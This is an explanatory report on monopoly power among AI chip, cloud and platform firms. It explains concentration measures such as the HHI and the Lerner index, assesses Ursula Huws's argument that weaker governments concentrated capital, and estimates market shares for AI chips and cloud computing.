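# Monopoly power among AI and platform firms, and whether weaker governments explain it

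## Market concentration, monopoly power and regulatory capacity

A few companies supply most of the specialised chips, rented computing power and leading models behind artificial intelligence. A similarly small group runs the largest search engines, social networks, app stores and online marketplaces, and some firms, especially Google, belong to both groups. Economists, lawyers and competition authorities disagree about whether these firms hold monopoly power, how they gained it, and whether governments could have prevented it. The labour scholar Ursula Huws argues that digital innovation arrived while governments were losing the power to regulate, and that this combination concentrated capital. Part of the disagreement is about words, because competition economists and Marxists use "concentration" differently, and people often use it as if it meant monopoly.

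### How economists measure concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of the sales in a market. The simplest measure, the four-firm share or C4, is the percentage of sales made by the four largest firms over a given period. The Washington think tank ITIF, in *Still Insignificant* (2025), used a C4 of 80% as the threshold for a highly concentrated industry and counted 42 such industries out of 889 in the latest US census figures, about 4.7%.

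The C4 leaves out how the four leaders divide the market among themselves. Suppose four firms share a market 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, while four firms in another market hold 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Both markets have a four-firm share of 100%, yet the leader in one is four times the size of its smallest rival. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, picks up the difference by squaring each share before adding:

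HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. A market split 40/30/20/10 scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, while one split 30/30/20/20, an example from the Justice Department's guide *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, scores 2,600. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so the index rises both when there are fewer firms and when their sizes become more unequal. It ranges from near zero, for a market of very many small firms, to 10,000 for a single seller. Macheel (2024) traces the index to two economists who worked separately. Albert Hirschman used its square root to study trade patterns in 1945, and Orris Herfindahl applied it to the American steel industry in 1950.

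US authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. Five firms of equal size give 2,000 and six give 1,667. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab. If the firms with 20% and 10% in the first example merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400. Under *Guideline 1*, shared by the two federal competition authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), officials presume a merger illegal if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. The companies can present evidence to rebut the presumption.

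### From concentration to monopoly power

Monopoly power is a firm's lasting ability to charge more, or offer less, than competition would allow. Almost any firm has a little power over its own price. A café, for example, can add a few pence to its coffee without losing every customer. The FTC therefore uses "monopolist" for a firm with "significant and durable market power", whether or not it is the only seller.

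Abba Lerner, then a graduate student, proposed the standard measure of that power over price in 1934:

L = (price − marginal cost) / price

The Lerner index is the share of a product's price that exceeds its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. A firm that charges £100 for a product with a marginal cost of £60 has an index of 0.4. Under perfect competition, rivals push the price down to marginal cost and the index is zero. For a profit-maximising firm, the index equals one divided by the elasticity of demand for its product, which is the percentage of sales it would lose if it raised its price by 1%. The index is therefore higher when a price rise would drive away fewer customers.

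In one classic model, concentration and the Lerner index move together. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, gives the derivation. Firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. Extra output lowers the price for every firm, and a firm with a large share loses more because it sells more units at the lower price, so it restricts its output more. Each firm's Lerner index equals its market share divided by the elasticity of market demand. The average Lerner index, weighted by market share, equals the HHI divided by the same elasticity, with shares written as fractions so that an HHI of 3,000 becomes 0.30. If the elasticity is 2, the average margin in the 40/30/20/10 market is 15% of the price, with the leader earning 20% and the smallest firm 5%.

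Under different assumptions, margins can fall as concentration rises. Syverson shows this with a simplified version of a model by Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano, in which firms with different costs sell differing versions of a product. A firm survives only if its unit cost is below a cutoff, c = (12γ·m·f)^(1/3), where γ measures how reluctant buyers are to substitute one version for another, m is the highest unit cost a newcomer might turn out to have, and f is the cost of entry. The average margin is a quarter of c. If buyers become readier to switch, perhaps because searching gets easier, γ and the cutoff fall, high-cost firms close, and low-cost firms pick up their customers. Fiercer competition has then reduced margins and made the market more concentrated. Syverson concludes that concentration is an outcome of competition and does not, on its own, show whether competition is strong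 or weak.

A firm with a large market share may have no power to raise prices if others can easily enter. The Justice Department therefore treats a dominant share as "only a starting point" and also asks whether the firm could keep prices well above the competitive level without losing its position to newcomers or expanding rivals. US courts have also looked for a high share. An article in the Network Law Review describes one appeal court's rule of thumb, under which a share of 50% rarely shows monopoly power, 50% to 70% occasionally does, and anything above 70% is unusually strong evidence. According to the Justice Department's *Competition and Monopoly*, US law condemns wilfully acquiring or keeping monopoly power, but not growth that comes from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

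Every market share also depends on how the market is defined. For example, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the FTC sought to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It said that Meta held a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market where Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition in November 2025. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Key Excerpts* that the judge relied partly on what people did when an app stopped working. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, its users shifted the largest share of their freed time to Facebook, followed by Instagram and then YouTube. Meta's share of time spent was modest once TikTok and YouTube were included in the market, and the judge found no monopoly even with YouTube left out.

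Defining a market too broadly can make monopolies look like a competitive industry. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Methodologies to Measure Market Competition* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which one industry category contains ten separate markets, each with its own monopolist. If the ten markets are of equal size, the three largest firms hold only 30% of the category's sales, so the category looks competitive. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Market Concentration* (2019) cites evidence that census categories are typically more than 100 times the size of a market as a competition authority would define it. This weakens both sides of the argument over national trends. Decker and Williams (2023), in *A note on industry concentration measurement*, observe that concentration in US industries has generally risen in recent decades, whereas ITIF finds the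 recent increases negligible. Both use census industries, so neither result is much evidence about AI chips or search engines in particular.

The Lerner index avoids the question of market boundaries, but it can mislead when fixed costs are high, because price has to cover those costs as well as marginal ones. Elzinga and Mills, in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, describe the Justice Department's attempt in 1995 to prove that Kodak had market power in photographic film. The department's economist estimated an elasticity of 2, which implied an index of 0.5, or a price twice the marginal cost. The court was not persuaded, because Kodak had enormous expenses that were not part of the cost of making one more roll. Software and AI models also require heavy spending before the first sale but cost little per additional copy. A high index for a technology firm might therefore reflect monopoly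 power, or only the need to recover development costs.

The index cannot be calculated for a service that is free to its users, because that would mean dividing by a price of zero. Monopoly power has to show up in other ways, such as more advertising, weaker privacy or poorer search results than users would otherwise get. In *Digital Platforms and Concentration*, edited by Rolnik, the economist Justus Haucap points out that a percentage fall in quality or privacy is extremely difficult to measure in practice.

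### Concentration and centralisation of capital

Marxist writers mean something else by concentration. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx used "concentration" for the growth of a firm's capital, meaning its machines, buildings and money for wages, as it reinvests its profits. He used "centralisation" for existing capital passing into fewer hands, as one capitalist takes over or ruins another.

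Neither process has to change market concentration. If the four firms in the 40/30/20/10 market each double their factories and sales, the capital in each firm doubles but the HHI is still 3,000. If a search company buys a robot maker, capital has centralised, but the HHI is unchanged in both search and robots. The processes often do go together with rising market concentration, especially when a firm buys a direct competitor. But while evidence about the size of firms can support a claim that capital has concentrated, a claim that markets have concentrated needs evidence about market shares.

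### The layers of the AI industry

The AI industry can be pictured as a stack of markets, each buying from the one beneath. The bottom layer is chips. Companies such as Nvidia design processors for the large volumes of arithmetic that AI needs, and specialist manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. The three largest Western ones, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use that computing power to train general-purpose models and run them for customers. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and tools that draft contracts or answer customer complaints. Many application companies own no model and pay a developer for each use. A firm that owns several layers is vertically integrated. Google, for example,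 designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. Each layer has its own market shares and its own Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), and high concentration in one layer does not imply high concentration in the next.

Platform owners can operate at several layers of this stack. A platform is a digital service that connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and sets the terms on which they deal. *Reframing platform power* (van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, 2019) quotes the economist Diane Coyle's remark that platforms have "features of firms and of markets". Amazon's marketplace, for example, is a business and also the place where thousands of other businesses compete under its rules. A company that already owns a platform can quickly offer an AI model to its existing users, and it may hold data that helps to train one. Some platform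 owners are also hyperscalers.

van Dijck and colleagues think that competition law handles this badly. Authorities usually examine one company in one market, they argue, while the power of the big platform companies comes from controlling the gateways between markets and from moving data among their own services. The objection has force, since a firm with an unremarkable share in each of several markets may still be very hard to avoid. It is also difficult to test, because nobody has an HHI for gateways.

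### Regulatory capacity and regulatory choice

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to make and enforce rules on firms. It has several parts, and a government can be strong in one and weak in another.

Legal powers come first, because an agency can only do what statutes and courts allow. Germany expanded its powers in 2017 by changing its competition law so that a service can count as a market even if users pay no money for it. Money and staff determine how far an agency can use its powers. The FTC's suit against Meta lasted nearly five years and spanned three administrations, and by the end the apps had changed so much that the FTC's description of the market no longer convinced the judge. Firms know their own costs, contracts and users, so a regulator must also be able to make them hand over the evidence. Market studies are difficult to conduct without such powers, according to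 the OECD's 2019 summary.

A regulator's ability to act across borders matters more for digital firms than for most, because a digital firm can serve a country where it has few staff and little property. Regulators can sometimes penalise foreign firms, as the European Commission did in 2018 when it fined Google's American parent €4.3 billion over the apps it made phone manufacturers install. A smaller state might find it much harder to change the same company's behaviour.

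The remaining part of regulatory capacity is independence from the regulated firms, meaning that officials can rule against a company without it being able to stop them through lobbying, the promise of later jobs or friends in government. Independence from elected politicians is separate, though the two can overlap. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, according to the law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). The ruling gives companies no say over the FTC, but it makes it easier for a company with influence in the White House to put pressure on the commissioners through the president.

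Regulatory choice is a government's decision to use, withhold or give up powers that it has or could have. The American HHI thresholds are an example. Suppose a market has seven firms with shares of 30%, 15%, 15%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%, which gives an HHI of 1,800. If a firm with 15% buys one with 10%, the index rises by 300 to 2,100. From 1982 to 2010, the authorities classed a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so the merged market would have qualified. In 2010 they raised the threshold to 2,500, and the same merger no longer met the test for a presumption against it. They returned to 1,800 in 2023. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that FTC staff were applying the 2023 guidelines to deals between AI companies in January 2026. The authorities changed the threshold themselves both times, without Congress first removing or restoring any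 of their powers.

The 2010 merger guidelines may have contributed to higher prices. They raised the minimum HHI increase for a presumption against a merger from 100 points to 200, though officials could still investigate and challenge mergers below that threshold. Macheel cites a study of US retail mergers between 2006 and 2017 by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman, which found that mergers that added 100 to 200 points led to price increases 2.9 percentage points larger than mergers that added fewer than 100.

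In other cases, capacity and choice are harder to separate. If a legislature chooses to halve an agency's budget, the agency may lose the capacity to regulate because it can no longer afford a five-year lawsuit. This could be described either as a weak agency or as a government's decision not to regulate.

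## Huws's argument that innovation and weaker governments concentrated capital

Ursula Huws, born in Wales in 1947, came to the subject through the trade unions. While working in publishing, she helped set up a research centre for trade unionists in Leeds, which opened in 1978. There she studied how computers were affecting office jobs. She published an early study of teleworking in 1981 and later held professorships at London Metropolitan University and the University of Hertfordshire. In the early 2000s she coined the word "cybertariat" for the workforce that computers and telecommunications were creating.

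Huws writes mainly about work, and discusses large companies mostly because workers have to bargain with them, so her argument about concentration is scattered. The fullest version is in *iCapitalism and the Cybertariat*, a January 2015 essay adapted from the introduction to her book *Labor in the Global Digital Economy* (2014). The closest passage is about the 1970s and 1980s, when mergers brought "an increasing concentration of capital" and governments had "dwindling power to regulate these companies", but the essay does not explicitly say that digital innovation and weak governments together concentrated capital. Readers have to piece together the rest from other parts of the essay, an interview, a short article and a later book.

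The technologies Huws had in mind were computers, mobile phones and the internet. Extending her argument to companies like Nvidia or OpenAI is reasonable, but the essay contains no evidence about them.

### Crises, technology and new things to sell

In an interview with Ling (2026), *Braverman and the Long Arc of Labor Process Theory*, Huws says that companies rarely adopt a new technology in earnest until they have a strong reason to, which tends to come after a big financial crisis. They then need to restructure their workforce, and they begin with the best-organised workers, who cost and resist the most. After the 1973 crisis, car makers brought in robots and printers went digital. Highly paid male print workers had to move to the same QWERTY keyboards that low-paid women were already using in offices, which gave employers a cheaper group to replace them with.

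This matters for any claim that innovation caused concentration. If a crisis pushes companies both to buy new machines and to merge, technology and concentration will rise together even if neither causes the other. Huws has long resisted treating technology as a force that acts by itself. One thesis of Huws's doctorate is that the "knowledge economy" is best understood as an effect of how companies divide up work and spread it across places.

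Crises also push companies to look for new things to sell. Huws calls this commodification, which means turning something that people did for themselves, or that the state provided, into a product sold for profit. Her early examples are vacuum cleaners, washing machines and radios, which followed the spread of electricity. People mostly bought them gladly because they were convenient and became cheaper. Later it became hard to live without them, because others assumed every household had them. She thinks this is how capitalism keeps surviving crises that seem about to end it.

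In the essay, Huws names four newer fields of commodification: biology, art and culture, public services, and "sociality", by which she means ordinary social life, such as friendship, gossip and flirting. She leaves biology aside because she has done no research on it. The other three lead to large companies in rather different ways.

Huws's explanation for concentration in art and culture is mainly technological and does not depend on weak governments. Once books, films, music and games were all digital files, publishers, studios, distributors and network operators could combine into single companies, which Huws says encouraged the concentration of ownership. This convergence also changed the strongest companies' incentives. A record company made its money from records, but Apple could use music to sell iPhones and Amazon could use e-books to sell Kindles. Neither needed to make much on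 any given title as long as the catalogue was big enough to attract buyers for the device. Writers and musicians lost bargaining power as a result.

Public services are almost the reverse case, because governments themselves created the market. Huws describes them handing work to outside companies "function by function, department by department, region by region". The contractors grew into multinationals, which could use cheaper labour abroad and reduce the tax they paid to the governments that hired them. Downey (2015), reviewing *Ursula Huws. Labor in the Global Digital Economy*, notes that on Huws's account, privatisation is less an attempt to shrink public services than a way to expand them as a source of profit. A government that privatises services may therefore spend as much as before.

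Huws's account of the commodification of social life is the part of her argument most relevant to platforms. A conversation that would be free in the street earns money for a network operator, a phone maker and perhaps an advertiser when it happens by phone. Huws says that companies such as Facebook extract rent, meaning income from controlling access to something, both from the businesses that advertise and from the users whose data make the advertising possible. She does not explain in the essay why so few companies collect this rent. New markets can also fill with hundreds of small sellers, as the market for mobile apps did, so commodification alone does not explain the small number of winners. Network effects are the explanation usually proposed.

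### From national companies to global ones

Huws divides the years since 1945 into four periods and warns that any such scheme oversimplifies.

| Period | Companies | Governments | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1973 | Mostly national, some of them state-owned | National plans, often made with employers and unions; some control through antitrust law | Many skills belong to one industry or company |
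| Mid-1970s to 1980s | Mergers; multinationals move factories to lower-wage countries | "Dwindling power"; subsidies to attract factories | Computers simplify and standardise many jobs |
| 1990 to mid-2000s | Outsourcing multinationals, media conglomerates, the first internet giants | Deregulation, privatisation, pressure on unions | Networks link computers; the web and mobile phones spread |
| Since 2007–08 | Global companies dominate, even in former public services | Austerity; little power to intervene locally | Digital tools are a normal part of nearly all work |

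Huws (2013), in *Less than zero*, attributes the relative order of the first period partly to company size. Most companies in the 1950s were still small enough to count as regional or national, so they had an interest in lasting arrangements at home. She gives more weight to the Cold War, when Western governments and employers made concessions to workers because they feared that unhappy workers would turn to communism.

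That fear disappeared after 1989, just as cheap computing and telecommunications let employers send office work abroad. Employers could now choose between workers in many countries, or recruit migrants for jobs that had to stay where they were. Indian companies could not have built a large software export trade without both the political and the technical changes. India removed barriers to software exports in 1992, and better networks let its programmers send their work to customers overseas.

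According to Huws, the international bodies that grew up alongside the global economy, such as the World Trade Organization and the European Union, forced open national markets and secured the free movement of capital and intellectual property. But they have, she writes, "markedly failed either to control the development of global monopolies" or to stop companies from using tax havens. She compares this with the start of the twentieth century, when antitrust laws let the more powerful states break up monopolies.

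The order of events in Huws's account fits poorly with the simple argument that governments weakened and companies then grew. In her passage on the 1970s, falling profits lead to mergers, which produce multinationals that move factories to lower-wage countries. Governments then compete for factories with subsidies. So concentration helped to weaken governments at least as much as the reverse. The two could still reinforce each other, but Huws gives good detail on how bigger companies weaken governments and much less on how weaker governments let companies grow further.

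Weaker governments could concentrate capital in several ways. A government that cannot or will not block mergers lets competitors combine. A government that outsources in very large contracts favours companies big enough to bid. Tax avoidance, which Huws stresses, could also leave multinationals with more profit to reinvest. Suppose two companies each begin with £100 million of capital, earn 10% a year before tax and reinvest whatever is left. The local company pays tax at 25%, while the multinational gets its rate down to 5%. After 20 years the local company has about £425 million and the multinational about £614 million. If sales are proportional to capital, the multinational's share of their market has risen from 50% to 59%, and the HHI from 5,000 to about 5,170. This advantage builds too slowly to explain how a company comes to dominate a new market within ten years.

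### Large companies and concentrated markets

Huws's own evidence is mostly about the size of companies. She uses rankings of the world's largest firms, and counts seventeen mobile phone companies, fifteen fixed-line ones, fifteen media companies and fifteen software and computing companies in the *Financial Times* top 500 for 2013. This supports the view that capital has gathered into very large companies, which Huws calls concentration, though Marx would call it centralisation when it happens through mergers. The rankings are little help in judging whether markets are concentrated, because the seventeen mobile phone companies could each have a national monopoly or all compete in the same countries.

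Some of her evidence points towards more competition. The same ranking included twenty-three companies from China, twelve from India and ten from Brazil, though American, European and Japanese firms had once almost filled it. Huws also writes that standardised production lets newcomers enter a market without the old companies' costs, so that profits are "dramatically squeezed". Established companies respond by guarding their intellectual property and developing products that are harder to copy. This could restore their monopoly power, but Huws does not show that it has done so across the economy.

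Huws comes closer to discussing market concentration in the preface to *Reinventing the Welfare State* (2020; Portuguese edition, 2022). During the coronavirus lockdowns, she writes, small shops, restaurants and cafés went out of business while the big companies that dominate online shopping and delivery increased their market share. Many of these companies paid no tax in the United Kingdom. She also says that neoliberal governments, which prefer to leave things to markets, were intervening on a scale not seen since the Second World War.

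Concentration rose during the pandemic while governments were doing more than they had for decades. This is only weak evidence against Huws's argument, because governments showed that they could close shops, pay wages and buy medical supplies, not that they could restrain Amazon. The lockdowns also sent customers online, and would have done so under even the most capable competition authority. Huws's argument depends on regulatory capacity in particular, so "strong government" is too loose a phrase to test it with.

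### Whether the argument needs both causes

The two causes could be related in different ways. Innovation might concentrate markets whatever governments do. Weak regulation might do it whatever the technology. Or each might have a modest effect alone and a much larger one when they occur together, which is the most distinctive version of the claim. It can be written as

rise in HHI = a·I + b·W + c·(I × W)

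where I is 1 in an industry with major digital innovation and 0 elsewhere, and W is 1 where regulation has weakened and 0 elsewhere. Suppose innovation alone adds 300 points and weaker regulation alone adds 200. If the two together add 500, they are simply separate causes that happened to coincide, and c is zero. If they add 900, then c is 400, and the combination really does matter.

Huws's examples do not settle whether concentration requires both innovation and weaker regulation. The media companies fit the view that innovation can be enough. The mergers of the 1970s came well before the commercial internet, which suggests that concentration can rise without the internet. The best case for the combination is the offshoring of work in the 1990s, but that is evidence about where companies employ people, not how many companies share a market. Estimating c would require some industries that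 had only the innovation and others that had only the weaker regulation.

Her reviewers have not pressed her on this. Downey is warm throughout his review and calls part of the introduction perhaps the most concise account he has read of how work changed. Cangiani (2023), in a *Review of Ursula Huws, Reinventing the Welfare State*, praises the way she connects the labour market to the welfare system. Their praise is little help in judging whether weak regulation caused concentration.

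Huws told Ling that Paul Sweezy and Harry Magdoff, two leading American Marxists who edited *Monthly Review*, were "so locked into the idea of monopoly capitalism" that they ignored other traditions, especially the French regulation school. That school studies the institutions, such as wage bargaining and welfare systems, that hold a form of capitalism together for a few decades. Huws recalls that the magazine would not let her use the school's term "post-Fordism", so she had to write a whole paragraph to get round it. Her four periods draw partly on the school's approach. On this view, weak competition law is one part of a wider breakdown of institutions that also affected unions, secure jobs and national industries. This makes her history richer, but it also makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one change.

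The political scientist Aaron Schneider makes a similar but more direct claim that deregulation and weakened states let technology firms become quasi-monopolies. In his account, the political change comes first and the companies take advantage of it. His claim is also about market dominance, whereas capital can become concentrated in a company that still has many rivals. This makes his claim easier to disprove, because it would fail if technology firms had become just as dominant where governments had kept and used their powers.

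### What "weaker" could mean

Neither writer makes it entirely clear what happened to governments. Governments may have become unable to regulate, which in the report's terms is a loss of regulatory capacity. This is the plain sense of Huws's "dwindling power", and of her remark that companies now shape people's lives in ways the local state has "little power to intervene in".

Much of what Huws describes, however, is what governments chose to do. She writes of the "willingness" of national governments to privatise their assets, and says that neoliberal governments "went on the offensive" against trade unions. Breaking a union takes laws, police and political determination, so a government that succeeds at it is hardly weak. The US government also chose to change its merger thresholds in 2010.

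Another interpretation is that governments stayed strong but used their power in new ways. They negotiated trade agreements, enforced patents and copyrights across borders, and wrote the rules under which private companies could run public services. The European directives of the early 1990s that opened up utilities and public contracts were themselves rules. On this interpretation, the state was reorganised to serve firms, and counting its rules or staff would show no decline.

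I think competition for investment is the hardest case to classify, because governments that are weak separately could be strong together. A regional government can refuse to subsidise a car maker, but the factory may then go to the region next door, so each government acting alone has a reason to pay. All of them would be better off if they agreed not to. Huws writes specifically about the ability of "any given national government". Tubaro (2026), in *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era*, sees the same difficulty in labour law today. Stronger rights for workers in rich countries may achieve little if companies can move the tasks to places with weaker protection, so she calls for coordination across countries.

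Huws appears to believe that governments gave up a good deal of power that they could take back. *Reinventing the Welfare State*, the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of her 2020 book, describes her plan for a "digital welfare state", in which public bodies would use platform technology to expand public services. The plan makes sense only if governments can still build and run such services.

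### Four predictions

If weaker regulation helped to concentrate capital and markets, four things should follow.

If weaker governments explain concentration, it should rise after governments lose capacity. The important dates for Huws are the mid-1970s, when governments' power over multinationals began to shrink, and the 1990s, when deregulation became general. A rise that began earlier would count against weak regulation as the original cause, though weak regulation could still have made concentration worse. Her own account of the 1970s, in which mergers came first, suggests that the timing will not fit this prediction neatly. The prediction also needs a time limit, because otherwise any rise in concentration over the following half-century could be counted as a delayed effect.

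If weaker governments explain concentration, it should be greater in countries with weaker states. This is difficult to test with global platforms, because the same company may lead the market in both Germany and Ghana, and the US government may be best placed to restrain it. Small countries also have room for fewer firms in many industries, so a fair comparison would have to account for market size. *Platformization and Informality* (Surie and Huws, 2023) describes technology companies testing new platform models in emerging markets of the Global South, where much work is informal. That fits the idea that weak rules attract platforms, but it does not show that fewer platforms survive there than elsewhere.

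Concentration should be greater in less regulated industries, but much depends on the kind of regulation. Merger control and rules that make a dominant company open its network to rivals should limit concentration, while expensive licences can increase it by keeping newcomers out. Governments may also regulate an industry because it is already concentrated, as they often do with water and electricity, so a simple count of rules could make regulation look like the cause of monopoly.

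Finally, concentration should fall when governments regain capacity. This would be the most persuasive evidence, because few other causes would reverse at the same time. But a company that grew under lax rules may keep its customers and data after the rules tighten, so concentration might only stop rising. The result would also depend on why the agency had not acted. More money and staff should help an agency that was unable to act, but would do little if its government did not want it to. A state organised around the interests of large firms might use them to enforce those firms' patents.

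## How concentrated the markets for AI chips, cloud services and AI models are

Huws's rankings of the world's biggest companies don't show how many of them compete for the same customers. Market shares show this more directly, though for AI they are mostly outsiders' estimates, because few of the firms publish how much they sell. On these estimates, the market for AI chips is far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market (an HHI of 1,800), and the market for cloud services is below it. The market for AI models is probably above the threshold, but the data are thinner.

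### AI chips

Published figures for Nvidia's share range from about 60% to 90%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) gave Nvidia about three-fifths of AI computing power. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (August 2026), gave it about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models. The report did not name who measured that share.

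Much of the gap probably comes from chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Until 2026 Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows, using shipments for the last quarter of 2025, that it makes a large difference whether the market includes these chips.

| Designer | Computing power shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share of all five | Share without Google and Amazon |
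|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 89.2% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | – |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | – |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| HHI | | about 4,820 | about 8,020 |

The last column better reflects the position of a company that wants to buy chips and cannot design its own. The middle column better shows who controls the world's supply of computing power. It should also become the better guide to competition, because Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

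An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. Analysts convert a chip by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. The unit relies on manufacturers' specifications, so it misses differences in memory, software and real performance. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates sales in the same unit, but the group warns that the true figures could typically be about 1.5 times higher or lower. If the Google figure in the table were wrong by that much, the HHI for all five designers would be between 4,400 and 5,300, still far above 1,800.

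Measuring market share by revenue gives more weight to expensive chips such as Nvidia's. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts Nvidia's data centre revenue at $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. According to 财联社, AMD, the second-largest maker of this type of chip, had data centre revenue of $6.7 billion in an earlier quarter that year. But revenue shares cannot properly account for chips that Google makes for itself, since nobody pays a market price for them.

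Nvidia's profit margins also provide some direct evidence of power over price. 财联社 reports a margin of 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data estimates that Nvidia's recent B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. That implies a Lerner index of roughly 0.8. As in the Kodak case, some of that margin has to pay for development. But Nvidia spreads its development costs over far more chips than AMD does, so it should need a smaller margin per chip to recover them, unless it spends correspondingly more. Nvidia's higher margin may still reflect a better product.

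Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Google orders its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC in Taiwan, and 财联社 counts Nvidia's long-standing access to TSMC's advanced production among its main advantages. If TSMC made every chip in the table except Huawei's, it would have 97% of the total, and the HHI for manufacturing would be about 9,430. Factories in Taiwan also do the packaging (joining the parts of a processor together) for nearly all advanced AI chips, according to an Epoch study reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. A company that took half of Nvidia's sales would probably still have to wait for capacity at the same factories.

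World figures also combine two markets that American export controls have partly separated. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chipmakers had more than half of the Chinese market by July 2026. A Chinese buyer can choose among Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon and Hygon, none of which is a realistic supplier to most American firms. Their output is small by world standards. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips.

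Nvidia has kept its lead as the market has grown enormously. Its data centre revenue in the year to January 2023 was $15.0 billion, about a seventh of what it now earns in a quarter. It is hard to tell whether its share has fallen, because Epoch's figures start in 2022 for Nvidia but only in 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, which makes Nvidia look more dominant in the early years than it was. There are signs that it has lost share recently. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes customers moving to AMD and other rivals even before Huang resigned in November 2026.

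### Cloud services

The market research firm Synergy estimates that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26% of the revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, followed by Alibaba and Oracle with 4% each and SpaceX with 3%. Anthropic, Salesforce and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, had 2% each, and another twelve firms had about 1% each (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

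These shares give an HHI of about 1,360. If none of the firms outside the list has more than 1%, they could add at most about ten points. The four largest firms together have 65% of sales, which is also below ITIF's 80% threshold.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have led the cloud infrastructure market for years, in that order. Their combined third-quarter share rose from 61% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and the rounded figures for 2026 add up to 61%. Amazon's share has been shrinking, however. It was over 32% in 2021, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025), and in the past year it fell from 29% to 26% while Google's rose from 13% to 16%. If both shares kept changing at that rate, Google would pass Amazon within two years.

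A worldwide revenue share combines very different services, counting the storage of a company's payroll records alongside the training of a language model. It doesn't show concentration in national markets, such as the one that the UK's competition authority has investigated. It also doesn't distinguish customers who could leave tomorrow from those who would need two years to move.

The boundary of the market is also getting harder to draw. The 2% market share that Synergy gives Anthropic comes to about $3.4 billion, but Anthropic's total revenue in the quarter was $17 billion, so Synergy evidently counts only part of Anthropic's sales as cloud infrastructure. Anthropic is also a big customer of the cloud companies ranked above it, so some of the same money may be counted twice.

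### Ownership of computing power

Cloud revenue excludes computing that companies keep for their own use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25%, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs accounted for nearly 4 million of those.

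The HHI must be higher than about 1,150. Google contributes 625, and the other four companies would contribute 529 if they split their 46% equally. Their unequal shares raise the total, as do the other owners, who hold the remaining 29%.

Google has the most computing power but ranks third in cloud revenue, because it uses much of its hardware for its own search, advertising and AI models. Meta owns a lot of computing power but has no cloud business. These firms affect competition in AI even where they sell no computing power to outsiders, because they decide how much of their hardware to rent out.

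Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented computing under the company that owns the chips, and ownership looks quite different from use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI computing power, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab at 1.0 million and SpaceX's at 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

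The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies is therefore probably too low, though Epoch thinks smuggling is too small to close most of the gap.

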